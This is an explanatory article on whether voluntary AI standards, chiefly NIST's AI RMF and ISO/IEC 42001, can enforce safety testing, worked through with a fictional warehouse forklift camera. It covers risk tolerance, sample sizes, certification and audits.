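# Voluntary AI risk management standards and whether they can enforce safety testing

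## What is a voluntary AI risk management standard, and what would it mean to enforce one?

A voluntary AI risk management standard is a published document that sets out how an organisation should handle the risks of the AI systems it builds or uses, but that no law requires it to follow. The two that come up most often are the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Critics object that a company can follow either one faithfully and still not know which safety tests its system must pass, or who can act when the system fails one.

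These standards are recent. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress gave NIST's director two years from 1 January 2021 to develop a risk management framework for trustworthy AI. The text of the law, available on govinfo, calls for a "voluntary" framework, so NIST had no choice on that point. Congress wanted common definitions, along with guidelines and best practices for developing trustworthy systems, assessing them and reducing their risks. NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023, and ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 that December. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the AI RMF, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", for public comment. SI stands for "super intelligence", which US federal documents now use for AI in general, superhuman or not, under an executive order of September 2026.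 According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

### Four kinds of document

People use the word "standard" for documents that do quite different jobs, and it is easy to credit one with the powers of another.

A framework gives organisations a structure and a list of results to aim for. The main example for AI is the AI RMF. NIST describes it as "a set of outcomes", like the agency's earlier frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy. Each organisation decides how far to pursue those outcomes and by what means.

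Guidance is advice on how to do something. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives advice on managing AI risk. It phrases this advice with "should", so an organisation that departs from it has broken no requirement. The distinction between a framework and guidance is blurry in practice, since NIST called the AI RMF "a guidance document for voluntary use" when releasing it. The distinction hardly matters for enforcement, because neither NIST nor ISO wrote these texts as a basis for certification.

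A certifiable management-system standard sets requirements, marked by the word "shall", for an organisation's policies, roles and processes. ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard of this kind for AI, as the better-known ISO 9001 is for quality management. An outside body can examine a company against the requirements and issue a certificate. The certificate covers the company's management system rather than its products, so a furniture maker certified to ISO 9001 can still sell a defective chair.

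Product and test standards set out how to build a particular kind of product, how to measure it, or how to show that it is safe. An AI example is ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 technical specification for assessing machine-learning classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories such as "person" and "no person". It covers measurement but does not set a pass mark for every use. In older fields, a single standard often includes both a test method and a pass mark. A bicycle helmet standard, for example, typically fixes the height from which the helmet is dropped and the maximum shock that may reach the head.

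NIST says its staff developed the AI RMF through a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. Outsiders could comment, but the agency decided what to keep. The agency also answers to the government of the day. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework.

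ISO and IEC develop AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42, which first met in Beijing in April 2018 and has around forty national standards bodies as full members. Experts from those countries draft the text in working groups, and the national bodies vote on it. Groups such as Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation take part as liaisons, without a vote. NIST's work is connected to this process. The 2020 Act directs NIST to take part in developing international consensus standards, and NIST borrowed much of the AI RMF's vocabulary from ISO documents.

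### Risk and testing, in a warehouse

To illustrate these terms, suppose a company fits its forklifts with cameras and with software that brakes the forklift when a person is in the way. In tests, the system misses 2% of pedestrians. The company and the figures in this example are fictional.

NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The 2% is a false negative rate, the share of people present whom the system failed to detect, so turning it into a risk requires facts about the site. If people step into the path of a truck 500 times a day, the system will miss about ten of them. If the driver also fails to notice one in 200 of the people the system misses, a truck will drive at an unseen person about once every twenty working days. The harm depends on the truck's speed and weight, and on whether the person can jump clear.

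Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose the company paints walkways on the floor and puts up barriers, which cuts the number of crossings to fifty a day. The dangerous event now happens about once every 200 working days, even though the camera itself is unchanged. NIST points out that residual risk directly affects end users and other people, in this case warehouse staff who may have had no say in buying the system.

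Whether once in 200 days is acceptable depends on the organisation's risk tolerance, meaning its readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. NIST says the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Under the framework, organisations should follow any limits already set by their sector, profession or regulator, and define their own reasonable tolerance where none exist. A hospital or an airline may therefore have little room to choose its own tolerance, while a warehouse with a new kind of camera could have a great deal.

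NIST refers to the ways of checking a system collectively as TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation). ISO 9000, the vocabulary standard for quality management, defines both verification and validation as confirmation by objective evidence. Verification confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, while validation confirms, in the wording NIST adopts, that the "requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled".

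The forklift camera could easily pass verification but fail validation. If the specification calls for detecting at least 98% of standing adults in a set of well-lit test images, a 2% miss rate passes verification. But the warehouse runs a night shift, and its staff crouch beside pallets and walk out from behind shelving. The camera may do much worse in those conditions, and validation should catch the problem. NIST advises pairing any accuracy figure with a realistic test set that represents the conditions of expected use, and warns that measurements in a laboratory may differ from the risks that emerge in operation.

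A buyer who hears only "2%" also needs to know what the testers counted and how many trials they ran. A system that misses 2% of people will sometimes not brake at all, but one that misses 2% of images may still brake every time, because the camera takes many images of a person in the seconds before a collision. Twenty misses in 1,000 independent trials are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of about 1.3% to 3.1%. One miss in fifty trials is also 2%, but it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 10%.

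### From standard to certificate

Conformity assessment means checking that a product or an organisation meets a standard. In its simplest form, the organisation checks itself and declares the result. A customer may insist on doing its own check, or an independent body may do one. People usually mean this independent check when they talk about certification.

ISO and IEC publish management-system standards but do not certify companies against them. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, often a commercial firm, whose auditors read its records, interview its staff and compare what they find with the standard's requirements. If the findings are satisfactory, the body issues a certificate that covers a stated scope for a limited period, and it can later suspend or withdraw the certificate. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, checks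 that the certification body is competent and impartial. However, a firm can sell certificates without accreditation, and these look much the same to a lay reader. In product testing, laboratories do the work of the auditors, and accreditation bodies check them too. NIST runs a voluntary programme that accredits laboratories.

Nobody along this chain adds a safety test that the standard lacks. If a standard requires the warehouse company to have a procedure for evaluating its AI systems, the auditor checks that the procedure exists and looks for signs that staff follow it, but does not send a forklift towards a dummy to see whether it stops. The accreditation body is further removed, because it assesses the quality of the auditing. The company can therefore hold a genuine certificate, and the auditor and accreditation body can have done their jobs properly, without anyone outside the company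 having looked at the 2%.

The chain does provide a sanction, because a company can lose its certificate. How much that hurts the company depends on how much customers, insurers or regulators care about the certificate. The company under audit normally pays the certification body, and this conflict of interest is one reason for having accreditation.

### What an enforceable testing duty needs

To enforce a safety test, somebody has to be able to establish that a particular organisation was under a duty to run it, that the system fell short, and that something follows from this. A vague duty makes all of that hard. "Enforceable" will mean here that a testing duty meets four conditions:

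1. It names who must test.
2. It says what the tester must measure, and how.
3. It sets a threshold, or a rule for setting one.
4. It gives someone outside the organisation the power to check and to impose a consequence.

It can be hard to say who should do the testing. The forklift system has a software developer, a truck manufacturer and a warehouse operator, and each might assume that another has done the testing that matters. NIST observes that developers often lack information about how others will use their system, and that those who deploy it may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer did not foresee. It says that everyone involved shares the responsibility. That is sensible advice, but an inspector could not use it to decide which company should have done the testing.

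The measurement condition is needed because of the problem with the 2% figure. Unless the duty specifies the unit being counted, the test conditions and the number of trials, a company can run an easy test and truthfully report the result.

A standard can give a rule for setting the threshold instead of a fixed number, because no single number could suit every site. A miss rate that is tolerable behind barriers may be far too high in a crowded loading bay. A rule might require the system to do at least as well as a trained human lookout, or require the expected number of dangerous events per year to stay below a stated figure. The rule must be specific enough for an outsider to apply it and reach a result the company dislikes. An instruction just to choose a "reasonable" level probably does not qualify, because if the company set its limit at 1% and the test came back at 2%, management could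 then decide that 3% was reasonable.

Outside power is the condition that voluntary documents are least able to meet by themselves. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI (OCC, 2026). Its headings include testing, documentation, internal audit and independent challenge, most of which could also appear in a voluntary standard. But while the warehouse company uses a voluntary standard to check itself, the OCC framework is for bank examiners. They have legal authority to go through a bank's records, and the agency can order a bank to change its conduct.

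Failing these four conditions does not by itself make a document defective. Congress asked NIST for something voluntary, and some practitioners welcomed that. Andrew Burt, a co-founder of the law firm BNH.ai, told the trade publication Datanami that part of the framework's advantage was being "voluntary, not regulatory" (AIwire, 2023). NIST also left out numbers because there was no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk across different uses. The conditions matter when someone offers adherence to a standard as evidence that a system has passed a meaningful safety test.

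The four do not all have to come from the same document, because laws, contracts and regulators can supply what a voluntary standard leaves out. The forklift buyer could require the manufacturer, in the purchase contract, to test on the night shift with a set number of trials and a maximum miss rate. A workplace safety inspector may already have the power to take the forklifts out of service.

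## What does NIST's framework ask an organisation to test?

Under the AI RMF, organisations should test an AI system before they deploy it and regularly while it is in operation. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which lists what organisations should achieve under the framework, covers nearly every stage of such a test, from writing down a risk tolerance to deciding whether to go ahead. At most stages, the organisation chooses the details, including the metric, the number of trials and the pass mark.

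### Four functions and 72 outcomes

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers the organisation as a whole, including its policies, training, dealings with suppliers and division of responsibilities. The other three can apply to a single AI system. The organisation uses Map to work out what the system is for, where people will use it and what could go wrong. It uses Measure to test the system and track the risks, and Manage to decide what to do about the results.

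Each function has numbered categories, and each category has numbered subcategories, so Measure 2.6 is the sixth subcategory in the second category of Measure.

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | An example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (2.3) |
| Map | 5 | 18 | The organisation documents the likelihood and size of each impact (5.1) |
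| Measure | 4 | 22 | Staff monitor how the system behaves in production (2.4) |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | Named people have the means to switch off a misbehaving system (2.4) |

NIST words most subcategories as outcomes the organisation should reach. Map 1.5, for example, reads: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Here and in most of the 72 subcategories, NIST does not specify who should do the work. Organisations are supposed to settle this under Govern 2.1 by documenting roles and lines of communication. That works inside one company, but the developer, manufacturer and operator of the forklift system could each document their own roles and still expect one of the others to run the test that matters. Govern 6 calls for policies on risks from third-party software and data, but it does not divide the testing between buyer and supplier.

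An organisation does not have to work through all 72 subcategories. NIST says that the actions in the Core "do not constitute a checklist" and that some organisations may select from the categories and subcategories according to their resources and capabilities. Once they have a governance structure, they can take the functions in any order, although NIST expects most to start with Map. A company could leave out Measure 2.6, the subcategory on safety, and still truthfully say that it uses the AI RMF, so it is worth asking a supplier that "follows NIST" which parts it uses.

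### One safety test, from tolerance to go-ahead

Suppose the warehouse company applies, in good faith, every subcategory that bears on safety testing. It first determines and documents its risk tolerance under Map 1.5. It might write "no more than one dangerous event in 200 working days", which an engineer could turn into a target for the camera. It might also write "low", which no test result could contradict. Either counts as a documented tolerance. NIST leaves risk tolerance to the organisation, so it supplies no figure, and Map 1.5 does not require the company to supply one. NIST also expects tolerances to change over time, and a company can settle its own after seeing the test results. However, NIST notes that some subcategories logically come before others, and a careful company would set its tolerance before testing.

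Under Map 2.3, the company then identifies and documents questions of scientific integrity about its tests, including experimental design, whether the data are representative, and "construct validation", which means checking that a test measures what people care about. This is good advice for a forklift camera, because it would probably lead an engineer to check whether the forklift brakes in time, as well as whether the software recognises people in images.

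The company chooses the number of trials, which determines how low a miss rate the test can demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of people, testers need about 300 independent trials without a miss. To show that it misses fewer than 5%, they need about 60. Twenty trials without a miss only rule out miss rates above roughly 14%, but a company that planned and recorded a twenty-trial test would still have documented its experimental design, as the framework asks.

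Under Measure 1.1, the company chooses how to measure the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant. It should also properly document any risks that it "will not – or cannot –" measure. For example, the company might decide that staging tests with dummies crouched beside pallets is too much trouble, and record that it has not tested for crouching workers. If a truck later hits a crouching worker, an investigator can see from the record that the company knew about the gap. But NIST asks only for a note in the file, whether the company could have measured the risk in an afternoon or nobody knows how to measure it.

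Under Measure 1.3, regular assessments should involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, "and/or independent assessors". An engineer from another team in the same organisation can therefore fill the role, perhaps one with the same manager as the developers. In an appendix to the framework, NIST goes further and says that the people who verify and validate a system should ideally be distinct from those who test and evaluate it. It also describes separating the people who build a model from those who check it as a best practice. NIST says that independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest, but it does not call for an outside laboratory in any of these passages.

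Measure 1.3 also covers consultation with users and affected communities, which in a warehouse means the people on the floor. The company consults them "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company with a high tolerance has less reason to talk to the people who bear the risk. This is hard to reconcile with an early concept paper for the framework, in which NIST named people who may be harmed by AI as one of its audiences and said that all stakeholders should be involved in managing risk.

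Measure 2 covers the test itself. The company documents its test sets, metrics and tools (2.1), then measures the system's performance "qualitatively or quantitatively" and demonstrates it in conditions similar to those of deployment (2.3). A company that tests only with standing adults in good light and then runs a night shift should fail to meet 2.3, but the company itself judges whether the conditions are similar enough. Because the measure can be qualitative, it might also be enough for supervisors to spend an afternoon pushing a dummy in front of a truck and agree that the truck brakes well.

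NIST gives fuller advice on accuracy in the chapter on trustworthy AI. Measures of accuracy should consider false positives as well as false negatives, which makes sense for a forklift because drivers may switch off a system that keeps braking for shadows. The measures "may include" separate results for different parts of the data, which could be the most useful breakdown for the camera. If one person in ten is crouching, an average miss rate of 2% could mean 1% for people standing and 11% for people crouching. A company that reports only the average has still followed the advice, because the advice says "may".

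Under Measure 2.5, the company demonstrates that its system is valid and reliable, and documents how far its results might not carry over beyond the conditions in which the developers built it. NIST uses a definition of reliability from an ISO/IEC specification, which describes it as the ability to perform as required, without failure, "for a given time interval, under given conditions". The company chooses the interval and the conditions. A one-week demonstration of a camera with a newly cleaned lens, for example, would not reveal that the camera may perform worse after three months of dust.

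Measure 2.6 comes closest to setting a pass mark. Under it, the company regularly evaluates the system for safety risks and demonstrates that it is safe, that its residual risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that it can fail safely, particularly outside its "knowledge limits". If condensation covers the lens, for example, the forklift should slow down or stop rather than carry on as though the aisle were empty. The company's safety metrics should reflect reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and the response time when something fails. These are the right topics for a forklift test, and a system can fail it if its residual risk exceeds the tolerance, but the company sets that tolerance itself under Map 1.5.

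The company uses the results to help decide, under Manage 1.1, whether deployment should proceed. It then chooses a response to each risk it considers high priority. Manage 1.3 lists four options: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk. The warehouse could put up barriers, buy insurance, leave the trucks in the yard, or have a director sign a memo accepting the risk. Insurance would transfer the cost of an accident without protecting anyone from injury.

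NIST says that if an AI system presents unacceptable risks, for instance because severe harm is already occurring or significant harm is imminent, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. However, NIST does not specify how to measure severity, and each organisation decides whether the rule applies to it, so in practice the rule will mostly stop companies that already agree they have a serious problem.

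While NIST was drafting the framework, the ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation, asked for more substantial guidance on whether to build or deploy a system at all, including guidance on alternatives that do not use AI. The final version includes a little of this. Organisations should know enough after the Map function to make an initial "go/no-go" decision, and under Manage 2.1 they should consider viable non-AI alternatives, which for the warehouse might mean a fence. The ACLU also wanted the framework to address the competing incentives of organisations that seek profits. NIST acknowledges in the published text that using the AI RMF alone will not provide the appropriate incentives.

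Roughly half of the 72 subcategories call for the organisation to document something, and none of them calls for it to publish a test result. Measure 2.6 is one of the few in its category that do not mention documentation. Under Manage 1.4, the forklift maker documents residual risks to buyers and end users, so the warehouse ought to learn about the 2%. Under Manage 4.3, the warehouse communicates incidents and errors to affected communities, so the staff should hear about an accident. However, an organisation can keep a full test report private until somebody with legal powers asks to see it.

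### One detector, two tolerances

Suppose two warehouses buy the same forklift, and its camera misses 2% of people in 1,000 realistic trials. One warehouse, a parcel depot, has documented a tolerance of 1%, so the camera fails and the managers return the trucks or add other safeguards. The other, a cold store, has documented a tolerance of 5%, so the camera passes and goes into use. Both warehouses have followed Measure 2.6. Sampling error does not explain the different results, because every true miss rate compatible with the trials is above the depot's limit and below the cold store's.

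The cold store's higher limit may be reasonable. Suppose people step in front of a truck 500 times a day at the depot but only 50 times a day at the cold store, which has barriers, and that drivers at both sites fail to notice one in 200 of the people the camera misses. The depot's limit of 1% would then allow a truck to drive at an unseen person about once every 40 working days, and the cold store's limit of 5% about once every 80. On these figures the cold store allows half as many of these incidents, so judging both sites by a single national limit on miss rates would rank them the wrong way round. I think this is the best argument for letting organisations set their own tolerance.

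The cold store needs no such reason, though. Without its barriers, it would also have 500 crossings a day, and a 5% limit would allow one dangerous event every eight working days. The managers might keep that limit simply because a better camera costs more than they want to spend. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's opening chapter, lists "resource considerations" among the reasons tolerances differ between organisations. Where no outside rule exists, the only constraint is that the tolerance should be "reasonable".

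Measure 2.6 arguably sets a minimum standard, since the company must demonstrate that the system is safe as well as within tolerance. NIST defines a safe system as one that does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. On a strict reading, the camera would fail at both warehouses, because a system that misses one person in fifty will endanger somebody sooner or later. But hardly any vehicle would pass on that reading, and NIST itself warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive. On a looser reading, whether the camera passes depends on which conditions the company has defined and how much risk it accepts within them, which it decides under Map 1.5. A firmer minimum comes from outside the framework. For example, a workplace safety limit for forklifts would apply to both warehouses whether or not they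 used the AI RMF.

A smaller test would make the cold store's result much less reliable. The testers would still have passed the camera if it had missed one person in fifty trials, but a camera with a true miss rate of 8% would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The Core calls for testing with "associated measures of uncertainty", but it doesn't specify how confident a company must be before it treats the risk as within tolerance.

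### Why NIST left the numbers out

NIST meant the framework to be this open. It lists the attributes that guided the framework's development, which include being "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" and offering a catalogue of outcomes and approaches instead of one-size-fits-all requirements. NIST also intended the framework to suit any AI technology in any sector and to work under different countries' laws. A document for hospitals, banks and forklift makers alike cannot set an acceptable miss rate for detecting pedestrians, so NIST leaves the choice of metrics and the "precise threshold values" to human judgment.

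The lack of agreed ways to measure AI risk is a separate reason. NIST warns that metrics can be oversimplified or gamed, that people can come to rely on them in unexpected ways, and that they can miss differences between affected groups. A supplier that knew the warehouse's test images, for example, could tune its camera to them. AI systems are also hard to compare with people because they do tasks differently. Unlike a human lookout, a camera doesn't get bored, but it may miss a colleague under a tarpaulin whom the lookout would recognise.

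In an appendix, NIST lists further difficulties that come from the technology. Standards for testing AI software are underdeveloped, and it can be hard to determine what to test. Changes during training, intended or not, may fundamentally alter how a system performs, so the 2% measured last month may not apply to the software the forklift is running today. Failures of large pre-trained models are especially hard to predict.

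Safety is harder to measure for some systems than for others. In 2023 there was no agreed way to measure how likely a general-purpose chatbot was to give dangerous advice, whereas engineers have long known how to count the times a machine fails to stop for a dummy. Whether a standard could set fixed thresholds for AI is disputed, but NIST could have made its framework stricter without setting any. It could have asked each organisation to set its safety tolerance before testing, in terms specific enough for a test to show whether the system meets it, and to report the number of trials. The wish to keep the framework flexible and usable by small organisations probably explains the absence of these requests better than the lack of consensus on metrics does.

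NIST acknowledges that, until the problems of specifying risk tolerance are resolved, a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts. This matters for Measure 2.6, which depends on a specified risk tolerance.

### The Playbook and profiles

Engineers who find the subcategories too abstract can turn to the AI RMF Playbook, an online companion in which NIST suggests practical actions for achieving the outcomes. In a slide presentation, NIST called it "a more detailed how-to". It may help a company that wants to test well but does not know where to begin. Users can also assemble their own guidance from the material and submit suggestions for others to use. When it published version 1.0, NIST planned to update the Playbook frequently and review comments on it twice a year. The Playbook is as voluntary as the framework, so a company can use the suggestions that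 suit it and skip the rest without breaking any rule.

Profiles are a more promising place for specific tests. A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting or technology, and NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples. It has since published one for generative AI. A trade association could write one for forklift cameras that specifies the lighting, the postures and the number of trials. A company can also draw up a "current profile" of what it does now and a "target profile" of what it wants to achieve, then plan how to close the gap. If the warehouse company wrote "300 trials on the night shift" into its target profile, its own managers would at least have something definite to check. But NIST prescribes no template, so another company's profile might contain no tests.

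### Does NIST know whether the framework works?

When NIST published version 1.0 of the framework, it did not present evidence that the framework makes AI systems safer. *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), a one-page chapter of the framework, says that NIST's future activities will include evaluations of the framework, including ways to measure "bottom-line improvements" in the trustworthiness of AI systems. It also encourages organisations to evaluate periodically whether the framework has improved their ability to manage risk.

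The chapter lists nine benefits that users can expect, such as clearer processes for go/no-go decisions, better information sharing, a stronger risk culture and more capacity for testing. All nine concern how an organisation works or what it knows, and none is a reduction in accidents. The warehouse company could gain all nine and still not know whether its forklifts hit fewer people, unless it also counted collisions and near misses before and after adopting the framework.

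In its *AI RMF Roadmap* (2023), a list of planned work published alongside the framework, NIST promised to develop methods for capturing and sharing what users learn, with help from experts in programme evaluation, and to use the lessons in revising version 1.0. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the agency's new AI Technology Evaluation will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in select areas. That could ease the shortage of trusted metrics, but grading models does not measure whether organisations that use the AI RMF have fewer accidents than those that do not, or how well the cold store's own cameras cope with condensation.

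### The revision

NIST expected to formally review the framework by 2028, but began revising it sooner for political reasons. In a notice now at the top of its *Executive Summary* (2023), the agency says that a revised version is in progress and cites the list of terms that the White House told it in July 2025 to remove.

In the Core, the instruction most obviously affects Govern 3, which gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes". It may also affect Map 1.2, which mentions demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. The words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in the Core, although Measure 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training AI models. None of the subcategories that the warehouse company followed from Map 1.5 to Manage 1.1 contains any of the listed terms. NIST could therefore carry out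 the instruction fully without changing its approach to metrics, sample sizes, thresholds and testers.

The draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 may go further than that. Under the numbering system in version 1.0, the first digit changes only with a major revision. An illustration in NIST's December announcement of the draft shows the same four functions, but the subcategories beneath them may or may not have changed. For anyone who wants firmer testing duties, the most relevant subcategories are Map 1.5 and Measure 2.6, which in version 1.0 let each organisation set the limit and then judge its own system against it.

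## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require, and what does a certificate show?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set rules for managing its AI systems, including rules for testing them, and to follow those rules. A certificate shows that outside auditors looked at a sample of the organisation's records and activities and were satisfied that it meets these requirements. The auditors do not have to test the AI system, and the organisation still decides how much risk is acceptable, as it does under NIST's framework. But certification lets an outsider object if the organisation has no test plan, keeps no results or ignores its own risk limit.

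### Clauses 4 to 10

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) is just over fifty pages long, and its core requirements take up about twelve of them, in clauses 4 to 10. Dhiman (2026) notes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that these clauses share their structure with ISO 9001 and with ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. The clauses follow the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, in which an organisation plans its work, carries it out, checks the results and corrects what went wrong.

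| Clause | Stage | What the organisation must do | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Plan | Determine its role, its interested parties and the scope of the system | Decide which depots to include |
| 5. Leadership | Plan | Set an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Name a manager for the forklift cameras |
| 6. Planning | Plan | Set risk criteria and objectives, and plan the assessments | Decide what miss rate is acceptable |
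| 7. Support | Plan | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled records | Train the people who run the tests |
| 8. Operation | Do | Carry out the risk and impact assessments and treat the risks | Assess the night shift and put up barriers |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Check | Monitor, audit itself and hold management reviews | Count missed pedestrians and near misses |
| 10. Improvement | Act | Correct failures and remove their causes | Find out why the camera missed someone |

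A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to meet all the requirements in clauses 4 to 10 that apply to it, whereas a user of the AI RMF can choose which parts to follow. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) breaks the seven clauses into 159 audit questions.

Many of the requirements oblige the organisation to make a decision but do not specify what it should decide. Clause 4.1, for instance, requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, and a warehouse company may well conclude that it is not. Similarly, ISO/IEC 42001 defines "effectiveness" as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so a company with modest plans can have an effective management system.

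### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

Annex A lists 38 controls, grouped under nine objectives. A control is any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, such as a policy, a procedure or a physical device. The nine groups cover AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for interested parties, the use of AI systems, and relationships with suppliers and customers. Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control. Annex C lists possible objectives and sources of risk, and Annex D discusses the standard's use in different sectors.

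An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A, and it can add its own. It works out which controls it needs to treat its risks, then checks its list against Annex A for any necessary controls it has missed. It lists the necessary controls in a Statement of Applicability and justifies each inclusion or exclusion.

The warehouse company might include control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, because it fits and configures the cameras itself. It might exclude a control on preparing training data because its software supplier trains the model. Both entries look reasonable. If the company had bought finished trucks, it might also have excluded A.6.2.4, arguing that testing is the manufacturer's job. ISO/IEC 42001 allows this because an organisation's role can determine which requirements and controls apply to it, and how far.

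The Statement of Applicability is therefore the first document to ask for when a supplier presents a certificate. Two certified companies can have quite different controls, and one may have justified leaving out the control a buyer cares about most.

### Risk, impact and testing

Clause 6.1.1 requires the organisation to establish risk criteria that support "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks". This is a little stricter than Map 1.5 in the AI RMF, because an auditor could reasonably object that a tolerance of "low" does not distinguish one risk from another. But the criteria need not be numerical, since organisations may use qualitative, semi-quantitative or quantitative methods, according to the compliance firm Speeki. A five-by-five grid of likelihood and severity would probably be enough if the company says what each level means and which squares are unacceptable.

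In its risk assessment, the company then identifies what could go wrong, estimates the likelihood and consequences, and compares the result with these criteria. According to a guide published by the Cloud Security Alliance, the consequences include those for individuals and society as well as for the organisation. A forklift collision therefore has to appear as an injury to a worker, not just as a compensation claim. Scrut's *How to carry out ISO 42001 AI risk assessments* points out that clause 6.1.2, which contains these requirements, gives no detailed guidance on how to meet them.

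An AI system impact assessment is separate from a risk assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as a formal, documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing impacts on individuals, groups and societies. A risk assessment starts from the organisation's objectives, whereas an impact assessment starts from the people the system affects. In the warehouse, these people include agency staff on their first shift, visiting lorry drivers and anyone whose clothing or posture makes them harder to detect. The organisation must carry out the assessment, but it decides for itself how serious each impact is and what to do about it.

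Control A.6.2.4 covers testing. According to Cyberday's *A.6.2.4*, a compliance-software firm's paraphrase, the organisation must have documented procedures for verifying and validating its AI systems and must specify how and when to use them. The consultancy Thamer James says that before deployment the organisation should then define and document its release criteria, record the verification and validation results, and meet its performance metrics. If a company writes "no more than 2% of pedestrians missed in 1,000 trials" into its release criteria, an auditor can hold it to that limit.

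No clause or control sets the 2%, the 1,000 trials or the lighting. The company also decides who runs the test, since ISO/IEC 42001 does not require an outside laboratory. It must monitor the system after deployment, but Tech Jack Solutions, another adviser on the standard, notes that the company decides how often. ISO/IEC 42001 improves on the AI RMF mainly in the first and last of the four conditions for an enforceable testing duty. A certified company has assigned responsibility for its own testing, and an outsider checks that it has done what it planned. The company still largely decides what to measure and where to set the threshold.

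### Where to find more detail on testing

ISO and IEC publish companion documents to ISO/IEC 42001. The standard refers readers to one of them, ISO/IEC 23894, for advice on managing AI risk, including deciding how much risk to accept. ISO/IEC's *Guidance on risk management* (2024), the European adoption of ISO/IEC 23894, describes the advice as something any organisation can customise. Companies cannot be certified against ISO/IEC 23894 or against ISO/IEC 42005, which covers impact assessment. CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* describes ISO/IEC 42005 as a process standard that does not require certification.

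The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing itself. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, a 2025 technical specification, gives an overview of testing AI systems and connects it to established software testing standards. It covers robustness to drift, bias and poor data, and is meant to help testers produce standardised, repeatable records. Part 3, *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems*, covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, and was still a draft technical specification in April 2026. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and Part 8 covers generative systems that work from prompts.

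These documents could improve the warehouse company's test considerably. An engineer who followed Part 2 would be more likely to test for a dirty lens and to write up the results so that someone else could repeat the test. But a company can obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without using the series, and general methods for testing AI do not specify how many missed pedestrians are too many.

AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* says that no widely adopted standard fully addresses whether a model performs consistently after retraining or a change in the underlying technology. If the forklift's software supplier sends an update every month, the company has to decide for itself how much of the original test to repeat.

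### How an audit works

Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to audits of all kinds of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which adds requirements for AI. India's national accreditation board, NABCB, reviews certification bodies using a checklist that reproduces much of both standards, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*.

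The company first applies for certification and proposes a scope, which can be narrow. According to the AIQI Consortium, an organisation can certify a single department, and a new business may be able to get a certificate before it is fully operational if its procedures and policies are in place. The certification body must make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The warehouse company could therefore leave out its forklifts and certify only the office that runs its customer chatbot, but it would have trouble including the forklifts while leaving out the night shift. The general rules also require auditors to consider shift work when planning their visits.

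Before the audit, the company has to declare any records, source code or data that it cannot show the auditors because they are confidential. If the certification body concludes that it cannot audit the system properly without them, the audit cannot go ahead until the two sides agree on access.

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents, including its AI policy and risk assessment, to learn how the company has designed its management system and whether it is ready for the full audit. Sigman, a manager at the certification body Schellman, writes in *ISO 42001* (2025) that this stage usually takes one or two days.

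Stage 2 typically lasts one to three weeks, depending on the scope. The auditors interview staff, watch the work and check records to see whether the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They might ask the forklift supervisor what happens after a missed detection, then look for the report on the most recent one. They could also watch a scheduled test, but no rule requires them to run one. They may do part of the audit remotely if the certification body has analysed the risks.

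Auditors rely on samples, and their reports must include a disclaimer saying so. Suppose a company has 40 test reports, four of which contain no results, and an auditor picks eight at random. The auditor has roughly a 39% chance of missing all four. A good auditor will improve these odds by choosing the reports that matter most, such as those for the newest software, but can still miss a serious gap.

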